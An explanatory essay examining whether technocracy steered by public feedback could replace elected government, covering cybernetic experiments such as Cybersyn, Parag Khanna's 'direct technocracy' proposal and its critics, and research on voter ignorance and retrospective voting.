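# Can expert government guided by public feedback replace democracy?

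## What does it mean to replace elections with expert rule and feedback?

Technocracy is government in which people chosen for their expertise, not by popular vote, make the binding decisions. Engineers, economists and social reformers have argued for versions of it for about two hundred years. Earlier advocates assumed that experts already knew what society needed, usually more production, and had little need to consult the public. More recent writers propose that officials learn what people want from surveys, complaints, administrative data and social media, and keep adjusting policy to fit. They argue that elections could then be reduced to a minor role or abolished. Parag Khanna's "direct technocracy" is the fullest modern statement of the idea.

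Here, democracy means government in which citizens with equal votes can choose and remove their rulers in contested elections. This thin definition leaves out courts, rights and a free press, which most democrats would also want, but it covers what the proposal would give up. Under this definition, a government that polls its citizens every morning is not a democracy if they cannot vote it out, but one that ignores every poll for four years still counts if it leaves office after losing an election.

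Technocracy, or rule by experts, is confused with both epistocracy and bureaucracy. Epistocracy gives more political power to citizens who know more, for example through weighted votes. It may keep elections, and a government that loses one must still leave office. Esmark (2017), in *The technocratic take-over of democracy*, argues that technocracy is at odds with bureaucracy as well as with democracy. Bureaucrats, as the sociologist Max Weber described them, work within legal rules and under political leaders, while technocrats rule on the basis of their knowledge.

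Arguments about who may rule usually use two terms from the German political scientist Fritz Scharpf's work on the European Union. Input legitimacy is a claim to rule based on citizens' part in making decisions, and output legitimacy is a claim based on the quality of the results. Elected governments appeal to both. A government of unelected experts has to rely on results, and adding public feedback is appealing partly because it seems to restore some input. In Esmark's account, the technocratic planners of the 1960s and 1970s were openly anti-democratic, while technocratic reformers since the 1980s have tried hard to use the language of participation.

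### Four jobs for experts

Much of the argument about technocracy is confused because people use the word for four different arrangements. A city that has to decide where its buses run can serve as an example.

In the mildest arrangement, experts only advise. Transport engineers model several networks, and the elected council picks one, even one the engineers advise against. Under delegation, the council passes a law that sets the aims and the budget, then leaves the routes to a professional agency, much as legislatures leave interest rates to central banks. The agency's decisions are binding, but the council can change the law. Under shared power, a network needs the approval of both the council and a chamber of engineers. Replacement abolishes the council. The engineers, or whoever appoints them, decide the aims and the routes, and residents give feedback through surveys.

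The full proposal is to replace elections, not just to delegate power to experts. A well-run central bank shows that delegation can work when a legislature can take the power back, but it is weak evidence of how the same economists would act if nobody could.

The boundaries blur in practice. The philosopher Jürgen Habermas, whom Esmark draws on, described a "technocratic model" in which the politician still signs the decision but has only a "fictitious decision-making power", because the experts have already worked out what the situation requires. Still, a city council that always defers to its engineers can stop deferring, and voters can elect one that will, whereas neither is possible once expert rule has replaced elections.

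### The feedback loop, with buses

Feedback is an engineer's term. A thermostat measures the temperature of a room, compares it with a setting, and turns the heating on or off until the two agree. Applied to government, the loop has five steps:

1. Sense what the public wants or dislikes.
2. Combine the many signals into something an official can use.
3. Compare the result with a goal.
4. Act.
5. Measure again, and correct.

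Suppose a city's bus office runs this feedback loop. Line A carries 900 riders an hour on six buses, and line B carries 100 riders an hour on two. In one month 190 complaints come in, 180 of them about crowding on line A. Should the office move a bus from B to A?

If the goal is to even out crowding, the move makes sense, because it cuts line A from 150 riders per bus to about 129. If the goal is to keep total waiting as low as possible, it doesn't. A rider who arrives at a random time waits, on average, half the gap between buses, so the move cuts the average wait on line A from 5 minutes to about 4.3 but raises it on line B from 15 minutes to 30. Across all 1,000 riders, that adds about 860 minutes of waiting every hour. The same complaints and the same buses therefore lead to opposite decisions, depending on the goal.

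So somebody has to set the goal before the feedback loop can run, and the loop doesn't determine who. The office could survey residents again about which goal they prefer. That would help, but somebody would still have to write the question, decide whether to include people who gave up on the bus years ago, and choose a rule for settling a split. An election settles these matters crudely, by a rule that everyone knows beforehand.

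Measuring a problem does not ensure that anyone corrects it. A thermostat switches on the boiler automatically, but the director of the bus office may read the complaints and do nothing, because she thinks line A's riders are fussy or because the depot manager is a friend. A complaint is a feedback signal, meaning information about public wishes that reaches rulers but does not bind them. Making her act would take a sanction, a penalty that someone can impose on an official for governing badly, such as dismissal or electoral defeat. If she fixes the buses without one, she shows responsiveness, the habit of answering or acting on what citizens ask for. Accountability is more demanding, because it requires her to answer for her acts to someone able to sanction her.

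A defender of the full proposal could reasonably reply that rulers who want to stay in power have their own motive to listen, since ignored grievances can turn into unrest. But that motive is weaker for grievances that don't threaten the rulers, such as those of Line B's hundred riders.

### From engineers in charge to government as steering

Accounts of expert rule usually start with the French writer Henri de Saint-Simon (1760–1825). In an 1819 parable, he argued that if France lost its three thousand best scientists, artists and craftsmen overnight, the nation would become a lifeless body. If it lost thirty thousand princes, ministers, bishops and rich proprietors instead, people would be sorry, but the country would carry on as before. He concluded that productive people should direct public affairs.

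An American engineer, William Henry Smyth, brought the word "technocracy" into use in 1919 for what he called national industrial government. Around the same time, the economist Thorstein Veblen argued that engineers could run industry better than its owners. During the Depression this grew into a movement led by Howard Scott, who wanted engineers to manage North American production and certificates denominated in energy to replace money. The movement drew enormous publicity in the winter of 1932–33 and then faded. The historian Richard Kuisel, quoted by Esmark, identifies its underlying assumption that human problems, like technical ones, have solutions that experts can find with enough data and authority. On that assumption, there is no goal to argue about, and so no reason to build a channel for public feedback.

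The idea of a feedback channel came from cybernetics, which the mathematician Norbert Wiener defined in 1948 as the study of control and communication in animals and machines. In *The Nerves of Government* (1963), the political scientist Karl Deutsch proposed thinking of government less in terms of power and more in terms of steering. A government, like a gunner tracking an aircraft, has to hit a moving target using information that is already out of date. How well it does depends on four quantities: the load (how much change it must follow), the lag (how long it takes to respond), the gain (how strongly it responds to a given error), and the lead (how far ahead it can predict). A system with too much gain and too long a lag overshoots. For example, a bus office that answers January's complaints with a drastic change in June may be correcting a problem that no longer exists and creating a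 new one.

Deutsch thought power persisted even in a government that steers by feedback. In one of his definitions, power is "the ability to afford not to learn." This describes the bus director, and it explains the weak point in government by feedback better than most later critics did: people with power can ignore the feedback.

### Experiments with the public in the loop

In West Germany, the chemist and systems researcher Helmut Krauch tested a public feedback system on live television. His programme ORAKEL ran in 1971 and 1972, and Schauerte (2023), in a chapter of *Frictions*, reconstructs how it worked. Experts debated in a studio while a panel of citizens, picked as a cross-section of society, interrupted them. Viewers telephoned in their opinions, students punched the answers onto cards, and two analysts explained the results on air. Almost 3,000 calls got through during the first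 debate, on environmental protection. About 80 percent of participants thought the system could establish what viewers believed, and about two thirds wanted its results considered in policy decisions. They had chosen to take part, so their enthusiasm is unsurprising. Politicians from both large parties asked what the system added to a parliamentary democracy.

Krauch had borrowed from the Delphi method, which the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, developed to bring experts to agreement through repeated anonymous questioning. In RAND's experiment of 1951, seven experts estimated how many atomic bombs the Soviet Union would need to cut American arms production by a given amount. They answered five rounds of questions and received summaries between rounds. Their estimates first ranged from 50 to 5,000 bombs and ended between 167 and 360. Schauerte notes that it was hard to check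 whether they had converged on the right number.

The most ambitious attempt was in Chile. By the end of 1971, Salvador Allende's elected socialist government had taken over 68 major industries and was struggling to manage them, as the historian Medina recounts in *Project Cybersyn*. An official, Fernando Flores, invited the British management theorist Stafford Beer to help. Their design had four parts: a network of telex machines in the factories, software that ran on a single mainframe and flagged unusual changes in production, an economic simulator, and an operations room where officials would see the results and make decisions. When truck owners went on strike in October 1972 to bring the economy to a halt, the government used the telex network to find lorries, fuel and open roads. Beer estimated that the network carried about 2,000 messages a day during the strike.

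Beer reports a minister's view that the government would have fallen on one night that month without these tools. Even if this is true, the network worked well in the strike partly because its users already agreed that they wanted to beat the strikers. The dispute over what Chile's economy was for continued outside the operations room, and Medina writes that Flores himself came to doubt that the system could do much about it.

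Cybersyn dealt with factories. For the public, Beer planned a separate system, later known as Project Cyberfolk, which he describes in *Brain of the Firm*. He disliked opinion polls and plebiscites because whoever writes the question has already framed the issue. People end up appearing to support policies they do not approve of, cannot raise anything the question leaves out, and may lie for fear of being identified. His alternative was the "algedonic meter", from the Greek words for pain and pleasure, a dial that a person could turn to any point between total disquiet and total satisfaction without giving reasons. Samples of citizens would watch a televised policy discussion in official meeting places, with about three people sharing each meter. A large meter, visible both in the studio and at home, would show the total of their settings.

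Beer had considered the problem of a director who ignores complaints. Everyone would see the needle fall and know that the officials had seen it too. This improves on a suggestion box, because people can organise more easily around a grievance that everyone can see. But officials could still watch the needle fall and carry on as before. Adding the dials together also hides division, since a country where half the people are delighted and half are furious gives the same reading as one where everybody is mildly content.

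There is very little evidence on how the meters would have worked. Beer's son built a prototype ring of ten, and about fifteen people, all friends within the project, tried it on a lecturer. They quickly learned to rig it by conspiring to swing their responses from positive to negative to throw him off. Beer also worried that people would react before they could see what a policy implied, and that the government might keep changing course in response. A factory trial was ready but never took place because the coup of September 1973 ended the project. The scheme was not meant to replace elections, and Allende's coalition had faced the voters that March.

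Beer wanted a state in which expert information could lead straight to action without waiting on bureaucracy. Medina (2011) argues in *Cybernetic Revolutionaries* that Beer never explained how to settle disagreements among the experts, and that it is unclear how he distinguished useless bureaucracy from the checks and balances that slow a government down to prevent abuse.

### Algorithmic regulation

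Forty years later, the technology publisher Tim O'Reilly proposed a Silicon Valley version of the loop in *Open Data and Algorithmic Regulation*, a chapter of the collection *Beyond Transparency* (2013). He called for a clear understanding of the desired outcome, real-time measurement, rules that adjust as new data come in, and periodic checks on whether the rules are working. He argued that regulations should be treated like software and constantly updated. His main example was the ride-hailing app, where passengers rate drivers and the company drops those who score badly. He thought this protected customers better than taxi inspectors did. He also imagined buses that would set their routes using the positions of passengers' phones.

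Cristianini and Scantamburlo (2019), in *On Social Machines for Algorithmic Regulation*, point out that O'Reilly's requirements are those of any feedback controller in engineering. They also warn against assuming that such a system's goal matches the public's. The critic Evgeny Morozov went further in an essay excerpted in the P2P Foundation's *Evgeny Morozov on the dangers of Algorithmic Regulation*, objecting that the scheme treats political conflict as a leftover of the analogue age that more data will resolve, when much of it comes from opposed interests. The bus example supports his objection, since no amount of data about lines A and B would make their riders want the same thing.

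This criticism is a little unfair to O'Reilly. In *Beyond Transparency*, laws still specify the goals, rights and limits, and only the detailed rules adjust automatically. This delegates the details but leaves the choice of goals to an elected legislature. His account of what keeps providers disciplined is weaker. He says Google has to keep its search results honest because users could otherwise switch to Bing, and an app can drop a bad driver because another is nearby. Both examples depend on competition. A government has no rival provider, and the usual way to create one is to let an opposition stand for election.

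## How would Parag Khanna's "direct technocracy" work?

Parag Khanna, an Indian-born American writer on geopolitics who lives in Singapore, proposes what he calls direct technocracy. In *Technocracy in America* (2017), he describes a government in which experts lead but are "perpetually consulting the people", partly through votes and partly through data. He wants to rebuild the legislature, the presidency and the Supreme Court, whereas O'Reilly would have left the legislature alone and automated the detailed rules beneath it.

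Khanna complains that the United States has too many representatives and too few administrators. He told Geopolitical Monitor, an online magazine, that the best governments are good at responding to citizens' needs and preferences, learning from policies abroad, and using data and scenarios to plan for the long term. Nearly every change he proposes would shift power towards people with management experience.

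### The design, office by office

Khanna would replace the single president with a committee of about half a dozen people, because he thinks one person cannot keep up with everything a president has to handle. His accounts of how its members would be chosen differ. In The Cipher Brief's interview *Fix What is Broken* (2017), he says voters would still elect a president, who would sit with six to twelve others. These would be either elected members of Congress or the heads of large merged agencies, so the committee could include officials whom no voter chose. A 2018 review of *Technocracy in America* on the blog Esoteric Revue describes a parliament that chooses all seven members from its own ranks, so everyone on the committee would have won an election.

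Khanna prefers a committee to a single president, writing that "seven heads are better than one, period." A Kirkus reviewer objected that he ignores Alexander Hamilton's case for a single executive. Hamilton's case, made in 1788, rested partly on the concern that when several people share an office, each can blame the others for mistakes. A committee may well make better decisions than one overloaded president, but a voter angry about a failed policy would have a harder time working out whom to remove.

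The House would become a multi-party parliament without a fixed election timetable. Khanna thinks several parties hold one another to account better than two do. He also told the Raddington Report that he wants mandatory voting and a legislature that uses big data to make up for low participation. Mandatory voting would reduce the need for big data, since participation would be much higher.

One of Khanna's smaller suggestions could matter more. He would have Congress's research service, which answers members' questions, prepare legislation and narrow Congress's options to "those which benefit the maximum number of citizens". He wants to shut out industry lobbyists, which is reasonable, but whoever draws up the list of options also decides what elected members cannot vote for. If the researchers concluded that a wealth tax or a border wall failed the test, a party that had just won an election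 by promising one would be unable to vote for it.

Khanna would replace the Senate with an Assembly of Governors. Each state would elect two governors, either on a joint ticket or as the two most popular candidates, and one would work in the state capital while the other worked in Washington. Khanna prefers governors because they have managed budgets and bureaucracies, whereas more than half of senators came from the House. Every state would still have two seats, so Wyoming would have the same number as California, which has more than sixty times its population. It is surprising that Khanna keeps this rule, since he calls the Electoral College undemocratic.

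Supreme Court justices would serve for ten years instead of for life. A committee of judicial experts would nominate them, and their confirmation hearings would cover how they think the constitution should change. The court would follow legal standards abroad and propose constitutional amendments, for example on data privacy, without waiting for a suitable case.

Khanna told the Raddington Report that the civil service is the most important part. He would pay officials better, give them longer careers and put fewer political appointees above them. He blames cuts since Ronald Reagan's presidency for the service's decline.

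By technocrats, Khanna means career professionals who rose on merit, which excludes many of the well-credentialed people who arrive with a new president. In his essay *Recovering the Promise of Technocracy* (2017), he argues that if Barack Obama's appointees had been true technocrats, they would have matched Ben Bernanke and Timothy Geithner's bank bailout with equally strong help for ordinary people. He adds that technocratic leaders would have seen immediately that Europe's austerity policies could not create jobs. But Bernanke was a leading scholar of the Great Depression and ran the central bank. If a policy Khanna dislikes is enough to disqualify such an expert, then his claim that technocrats govern well is true by definition.

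### Swiss votes and Singaporean officials

Khanna borrows Switzerland's national votes on particular policies. The country has held more than half of the world's plebiscites since 1848, according to the blog's review of *Technocracy in America*. The review quotes Khanna as writing that 100,000 signatures are enough to propose a law or a constitutional amendment, or to challenge one. The actual rules differ slightly. It takes 100,000 signatures to force a national vote on a constitutional amendment, and 50,000 to force one on a law that parliament has just passed. The result of either vote binds the government. Khanna also admires the seven-member Swiss executive and points out that a committee of seven leads China too.

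Khanna models the civil service on Singapore's. Every ministry has scenario planners, who work out several possible futures for ministers to consider. The government sets performance targets and checks them regularly. Each cabinet minister works with a permanent secretary, a career official who knows the field, and civil servants learn a new portfolio with each promotion. Committees of experts then use election results, surveys and other data to choose the policies they judge to be in society's long-term interest.

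A Swiss referendum overrules the experts. Swissinfo's *Parag Khanna gives his prescription for democracy* points out that participation in Singapore is only consultative and depends on the goodwill of the ruling dynasty. Suppose experts recommend a higher pension age and 60 percent of the public opposes it. Swiss voters could block the change, while ministers in Singapore could note the objection and go ahead. The Esoteric Revue review interprets the book as favoring the Swiss approach, with referendums as a check on both the executive and the bureaucracy. In his own summaries, Khanna mostly says that he wants the best of both, which leaves unclear whether officials would have to follow the vote.

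When The Cipher Brief asked whether any of this would work in a country as large and diverse as the United States, Khanna answered that Americans can pick individual features from foreign systems, as if from a menu. But some of those features depend on each other. Swiss parties share the executive partly because a party left out could collect signatures to challenge any law it disliked. Without that threat, seven Americans sharing a presidency might deadlock as Congress does.

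### Why Khanna puts delivery before voting

Khanna's main argument, in passages that the Ukrainian philosopher Yevhen Laniuk quotes in *Utopia Revived* (2020), is that ordinary people care whether they feel safe, can afford their homes, have stable work and have a plan for growing old. They do not measure their lives by how democratic their state is. He sees democracy as one principle to observe on the way to "the higher objective of good governance". In Scharpf's terms, Khanna thinks that input legitimacy can never make up for a failure to deliver the basics. He even writes that China's rise has shown that delivery without democracy is better than too much democracy at the expense of delivery.

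The idea is appealing because a parent who cannot find a decent school gets little comfort from having chosen the politician responsible. Khanna's list of what everyone wants also includes freedom of expression, not just roads and growth. But people who agree on the list can still disagree about how much of each item they want and who should pay. For example, the list includes "quality housing", but no government can keep houses cheap for buyers while their prices rise for owners.

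He also argues that the public is already moving towards his view. He told Geopolitical Monitor that, according to the World Values Survey, an international study of attitudes, two thirds of Europeans and Americans considered democratic government essential at the time of the Second World War, and fewer than a third do now. The survey began in 1981, so it cannot show what people thought during the war. His figures resemble a well-known comparison between older and younger respondents, which counted only those who rated the importance of democracy at ten out of ten. Younger people may well be less attached to democracy than their grandparents, but a rating of nine does not mean that someone wants to live without it.

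Khanna thinks data can also show what people want more faithfully than their representatives do. He writes that data-driven direct technocracy is superior to representative democracy because it "dynamically captures the desires of people" and cuts out special interests and corrupt middlemen. He thinks social media should become "a strategic tool for gathering knowledge about citizens' priorities". Online posts may be a poor measure of public opinion, but even perfect data would leave him with a difficulty, because he also writes that data "helps to balance what people want with what is good for them".

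Measuring a wish and balancing it against something else are separate jobs. Suppose that officials score two options from 0 to 1, once for popularity and once for expected benefit. A fuel tax scores 0.3 for popularity and 0.9 for benefit, while leaving fuel untaxed scores 0.7 and 0.2. If popularity has weight *w* and benefit has the rest, the tax wins when

0.3*w* + 0.9(1 − *w*) > 0.7*w* + 0.2(1 − *w*),

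which holds for any *w* below about 0.64. Better data would make the four scores more accurate. It would not tell the officials whether *w* should be 0.5 or 0.8, and that choice decides whether drivers pay the tax. Khanna objects to representatives because they stand between what people want and what the government does. His experts would stand in the same place.

### How much information does a vote carry?

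Supporters of government by data also argue that elections collect little information from voters. Information theory measures information in bits, and one bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. A voter who chooses among four equally likely parties supplies log₂ 4 = 2 bits, once every four or five years. In a safe seat where nine people in ten vote the same way, a vote supplies less than half a bit because it is easy to predict. American ballots are longer, but even twenty two-way contests every two years come to at most ten bits a year. A survey with thirty questions and five possible answers to each can collect about 70 bits from one person in a quarter of an hour. People also tend to decide better when feedback is quick and specific, and elections provide slow, general feedback.

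The arithmetic is right, but democracies get most of their information from sources other than elections. Officials read opinion polls, newspapers and letters from constituents, take phone calls, meet lobbyists and donors, and notice when the stock market crashes. An election is a very inefficient way to measure opinion on a single question, since a random sample of 1,000 people gives an answer to within about three percentage points. But an election, unlike a survey, can force a government to leave and settle who takes over, and one bit is enough for that. So the argument is a good reason for elected governments to run more surveys, but not much reason to drop elections.

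### Would Khanna keep elections?

In some interviews, Khanna sounds like he wants to reform democracy. He told The Cipher Brief that "you still get to elect your president". He told Swissinfo that he does not want to abolish democracy and would like more direct rights on the Swiss model. He also said that his publisher's choice of titles could mislead people. *To save America, break up the presidency*, Landy's interview for Fast Company, presents Khanna's design as a way to strengthen American democracy.

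At other times he has much less patience with it. He told the Raddington Report that he could replace "a whole lot of politicians with IBM Watson", a question-answering computer system. His Washington Post interview ran under the headline *The U.S. Might Be Better Off Without Congress — And A President*. Editors usually write headlines, so he may not have chosen it, but the sentence ranking data-driven technocracy above representative democracy is his own.

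Khanna's proposal fits different ones of the four arrangements depending on the version. If parliament chooses the seven executives from its own members and a strong civil service carries out the laws, he is proposing delegation, which several European countries already come close to. If agency heads join the presidency with votes, and elected politicians cannot dismiss them, he is proposing shared power. The plan for the congressional research service begins as advice and becomes shared power once Congress can no longer choose anything outside the list. The claim that data can do a representative's job better than a representative leads to replacement, because if it is true, there is little reason to keep representatives.

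On a charitable reading, Khanna only means American-style representative democracy, with two parties, powerful lobbies and long gaps between votes. This fits most of what he told interviewers, but it fits less well with the sentence about China, or with his remark to Swissinfo that it is better for the same political powers to stay in charge for a long time and talk with citizens every day. Nobody can guarantee that the same powers will stay in charge while voters are free to choose someone else.

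Khanna's proposed institutions are therefore milder than his arguments for them. Anyone who cites him in favour of abolishing elections can use his arguments but has to reject most of the constitution he proposes.

### Liberty, surveillance and a Swiss initiative that never existed

Laniuk compares Khanna's state to the island in Thomas More's *Utopia*, where wise rulers arrange everything for the general good and citizens watch one another. He objects that such a state lets rulers sacrifice liberty for better results. On the liberal view he defends, a policy is legitimate because free and equal citizens arrived at it through a shared procedure, not because it matches a truth that philosophers or data analysts found without them. He also considers the proposal to learn citizens' priorities from social media to be surveillance. Finally, he asks how a society that had discarded its democratic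 institutions could take power back from technocrats who abused it.

Laniuk overstates some of this. He writes as if Khanna rejected the people's sovereignty altogether, although the design includes elections and referendums. Laniuk's warning about concentration camps also has little to do with a seven-member presidency. The threat from data collection depends on what the government records. A ministry can count complaints about hospitals in each district without keeping the names of the people who complain. Khanna's phrase about gathering knowledge covers both practices, and citizens who suspect that the government is keeping names will be more careful about what they post.

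Laniuk's argument about the place of freedom in the scheme is stronger. Khanna lists freedom of expression among the things a good government provides, alongside dependable childcare and access to jobs. A government can provide a little less of one good to provide more of another, but a right is meant to stop it from making that trade.

In Swissinfo's *A critic who misunderstands Swiss democracy*, the journalist Adrienne Fichter identifies a factual error by Khanna. He claimed that the Swiss trust direct democracy so much that they find their parliament irritating, and that someone had recently launched an initiative to abolish it. René Lenzin of the Swiss Federal Chancellery said that nobody had launched or submitted any such initiative. Khanna may have been thinking of a plan to fill the lower house by drawing lots, which would have kept parliament in place. Switzerland is his main example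 of citizens deciding for themselves, but the Swiss do so alongside a parliament, and surveys show that they have great confidence in it.

Fichter's four other points are disagreements more than corrections. For example, she reports that Khanna sees China's censorship of comments on the social networks Weibo and WeChat as a sign that the authorities take criticism of pollution and corruption seriously. Censors do have to read the comments they delete, but that is very weak evidence that the authorities take the criticism seriously.

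In her best point, she asks whether Khanna's neutral experts would treat a mostly hostile Facebook discussion of immigration as a decision by the people, which they must carry out. She finds no answer in the book. A Swiss vote on an initiative does count as such a decision. In February 2014, 50.3 percent of voters backed an initiative to limit immigration, and its text went into the constitution. Parliament later carried it out in a much weaker form than its sponsors wanted, so even a binding vote left room for evasion. But everyone could compare what the voters had approved with what parliament did, which would be impossible with a Facebook thread.

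### What Khanna has argued since

The pandemic made Khanna more confident in technocracy. In *The Pandemic Proves Only Technocrats Can Save Us*, he argued that technocratic expertise is essential to preventing catastrophes, from Covid to climate change. In *The New 'End of History'*, he wrote that if any political system had emerged victorious from the pandemic, it was "Asian democratic technocracy". *Technocratic Deliberation and Asian Peace* (2025) extends the idea to diplomacy, proposing to handle Asia's territorial flashpoints through what he calls Technocratic Peace Theory instead of the usual legal approach.

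In a May 2025 talk at the Council on Foreign Relations, *The Stability of Nations and the Next World Order*, Khanna said he was writing an essay on a "technocratic republican empire" as a model for the American state. He also presented an index of countries built from 26 variables. It combines a score for "strength", which includes population and industrial capacity, with one for "stateness", which includes public services and infrastructure. He calls the total stability. Switzerland ranked first, Germany second and the United States sixth. Khanna wants Americans to learn from what China and Singapore do well, though he said he did not want the country to lose any more of its democratic characteristics. The top two countries in his index are electoral democracies, which is awkward for the stronger version of his argument.

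His practical advice in that talk was to delegate infrastructure, health care or a national investment fund to independent managers, much as governments do with central banks. He said parliaments could still oversee them. He also said such projects need not wait for Congress, because a president could commit to a ten-year vision. An American president can win only two four-year terms, so the last years of any such plan would depend on whoever voters chose next.

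## Do voters know too little to govern?

Khanna defends expert rule mainly by pointing to what governments deliver. An older argument is that voters know too little to choose well. Plato made it in the *Republic*, around 375 BC, with a story about a ship. The shipowner, who represents the people, is bigger and stronger than everyone else on board, but he is slightly deaf and short-sighted, and he knows little about sailing. The sailors, who represent politicians, quarrel over who should steer, although none of them has learned navigation. They get the helm by flattering or drugging the owner, and they call the one man who studies the stars and winds a useless stargazer.

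In Plato's ship analogy, the owner only needs to recognise someone who can navigate, and he fails to. Modern critics make much the same complaint about voters, who rarely decide policy themselves but have to tell competent candidates from persuasive ones. Plato also assumes that everyone on board wants to go to the same port.

### Why voters don't study politics

In 1957 the economist Anthony Downs explained why sensible people might stay ignorant about politics. A person who researches cars before buying one gets the car she picks, but a voter who researches candidates still gets whichever one the other voters pick, because one vote almost never decides an election. Economists call this rational ignorance.

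Andrew Gelman, Nate Silver and Aaron Edlin estimated that an average American voter had about a 1 in 60 million chance of deciding the 2008 presidential election. If the better candidate's victory was worth $10,000 to her, her vote was worth about a sixtieth of a cent, which is less than the value of the time it takes to read one newspaper article.

The American philosopher Jason Brennan (2011), in *The Right to a Competent Electorate*, thinks that studying isn't worthwhile for altruistic voters either, but that is less clear. If the better candidate would be worth $1,000 to each of 300 million Americans, a 1 in 60 million chance of deciding the election for that candidate is worth $5,000 to the country. A few evenings of reading that raised a voter's chance of choosing correctly by ten percentage points would then be worth about $500 to other people. Still, few people will give up their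 evenings for an expected $500 spread over a whole country, and in a safe state the chance of deciding the election is far smaller.

Ignorance might do little harm if voters' mistakes cancelled out. Suppose that 1,000 voters out of 10,000 know which of two policies is better and the other 9,000 toss a coin. The better policy gets about 5,500 votes and wins. But if 60 percent of the 9,000 vote for the worse policy, the better one gets only 4,600 votes and loses.

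The economist Bryan Caplan argues in *The Myth of the Rational Voter* (2007) that voters tend to err in the same direction. He used a 1996 survey that asked 1,510 members of the American public and 250 economists the same questions about the economy. The public was more hostile to foreign trade, more worried about technology destroying jobs, and more pessimistic. Many people also blamed foreign aid for the economy's troubles, although it took up about one percent of the federal budget. Most of the gap between the public and the economists remained after Caplan accounted for differences in income, job security and political ideology. His explanation is that a comforting false belief about trade does a voter no harm, whereas a false belief about his own business could ruin him.

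The survey shows that the public's errors, if they are errors, don't cancel out, but it doesn't show that the economists were right on every question. Later research on trade with China, for example, found deeper and longer-lasting local job losses than most economists had expected.

### What voters know

In their classic 1996 study of political knowledge, Michael Delli Carpini and Scott Keeter analyzed more than 2,000 factual questions that American pollsters had asked over about fifty years. Only 41 percent of the questions could be answered by more than half of the public. In a 2016 survey by the Annenberg Public Policy Center, 26 percent of Americans could name all three branches of their government.

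Some of these tests understate what people know. In 2000, coders for the American National Election Studies marked people wrong if they described William Rehnquist as a Supreme Court justice but didn't say he was the chief justice. But better marking wouldn't come close to removing the problem, and few political scientists dispute that most voters know little about policy.

Researchers disagree about how much a voter needs to know. In 1988, Californians faced five competing ballot measures on car insurance, all long and technical. The political scientist Arthur Lupia surveyed 339 voters as they left the polls. Those who knew little about the measures, but knew which one the insurance industry supported, voted much like those who had studied the details. Voters can use party labels and endorsements in the same way, as long as they know whose advice to trust and the adviser isn't misleading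 them. A voter who relies on a dishonest source may do worse than one who chooses at random.

### Brennan's jury

Brennan argues that voter ignorance is a matter of justice. He imagines three juries that each convict a defendant. The first ignores the trial, the second relies on bizarre conspiracy theories, and the third convicts a man because he is a Muslim. He thinks no government should enforce these verdicts, even if the defendant is guilty, because of how the jurors reached them.

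He derives the competence principle from these cases. Under this principle, it is unjust to take away people's life, liberty or property by force, or to significantly change their prospects, through decisions that are incompetent or morally unreasonable, or made by people who are. Voters choose who will hold this power, and everyone has to live with the result, including children, resident foreigners and the outvoted minority. So, he argues, everyone affected has a right to a competent electorate, just as defendants have a right to a competent jury.

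Brennan proposes a moderate epistocracy, in which citizens would take something like a driving test on basic social science and the candidates, and only those who passed could vote. The philosopher David Estlund had objected that knowing better doesn't entitle anyone to rule. Brennan replies that he needs only the weaker premise that incompetence disqualifies people from having power over others.

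This reply also limits how far his argument supports technocracy, because his scheme keeps elections. A case for abolishing them would also have to show that some group of officials is competent, and the principle applies as strictly to ministers and bureaucrats as to voters.

The jury analogy also has problems. A court can question a few dozen people, seat twelve, and make them listen to the same evidence for days while two lawyers attack each other's case, but a government would have to screen tens of millions of voters and could not make any of them study the evidence. Brennan also says that a usually competent jury has no authority in any case it decides badly. By that standard an exam isn't enough, because someone who passes it can still vote out of habit or prejudice. *Democratic Legitimacy and the Competence Obligation* similarly argues that restricting the vote cannot guarantee a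 competent decision. It suggests putting more of the burden on parties, because voting competently would be easy if every party on the ballot were sound.

Brennan himself discusses several objections to the exam. It would fail Sally, who knows nothing about the candidates but sensibly follows her well-informed sister. Its designers would also have to decide how much economics matters in an election mainly about civil liberties. Reasonable people will disagree about where to set the pass mark. Brennan accepts that this makes an exam somewhat unjust, but he thinks universal suffrage is more unjust.

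The objection that worries me​n and women on the losing side of such tests most is demographic.

Political knowledge in the United States rises with income and education, so the people who passed would be better off than the people who failed, and they might share blind spots that outweigh what they know. A voter who owns a car may pass without knowing that the last bus leaves before the night shift ends. Exams can also be used to exclude people deliberately, as when officials in the American South used literacy tests for decades to keep Black citizens from voting. Brennan himself says only that restricted suffrage would probably produce better results, and that nobody knows for sure.

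### Floods, relief cheques and sharks

Tests of what voters can recall don't show whether ignorance leads to bad government. Healy and Malhotra (2009) came closer to measuring the harm in *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*. They compared federal disaster spending with votes in 3,141 American counties over the five presidential elections from 1988 to 2004. They followed each county over time and allowed for national swings, so they could estimate what voters rewarded.

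Voters rewarded the president's party for disaster relief. When relief spending in a county rose from $1 to $10 per person, the party gained about 0.77 percentage points there, or roughly one extra vote per $27,000 of relief. Only direct payments to individuals had this effect. Collective relief, such as money for clearing debris, won no votes, and neither did spending on preparedness. Yet Healy and Malhotra estimated that each dollar spent on preparedness prevented about $7 of damage within one election cycle and about $15 in the long run. From 1985 to 2004, the government spent an average of $3.05 billion a year on relief and $195 million on preparedness.

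This is stronger evidence against voters than any quiz, because it measures the cost of their behaviour. It is also a problem for government by feedback. Families whose homes have flooded will complain and ask for money, while hardly anyone thanks the government for a levee that held. Officials who followed this feedback would make the same mistake as officials chasing votes. They might build more levees if they ignored it, but then the public's feedback would not be guiding them.

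Voters show more support for disaster preparedness in surveys than in their votes. The 2035 Initiative's *Voters care about disaster preparedness just as much as relief* summarises a 2022 study in which voters were more interested in preparedness than legislators tend to assume. Route Fifty's *Why People Resist Disaster Preparedness Spending* (2021) reports research that traced opposition to missing or mistaken information about the benefits, which suggests that explaining them could help. But levees are easy to support in a survey when they don't compete with other priorities. In late 2006, a year after Hurricane Katrina, 30 percent of New Orleans residents put repairing levees, pumps and floodwalls among their top two priorities for rebuilding. By mid-2008, only 2 percent of the city's voters named flood protection as their top concern. The two questions differed, but probably not enough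 to explain such a large fall.

A more famous line of research suggests that voters punish leaders for bad luck. In *Blind Retrospection* (2004), Achen and Bartels argued that voters regularly blame governments for droughts, floods and even shark attacks. In July 1916, sharks killed four people on or near the New Jersey shore, and resorts reported vacancy rates of 75 percent in high season. That November, Woodrow Wilson's share of the vote fell by about three percentage points in the four beach counties, compared with the rest of the state. A 2012 post on The Dish, *Obama Should Pray For Rain*, quotes Bartels's estimate that overly wet or dry weather lost Al Gore 2.8 million votes in 2000.

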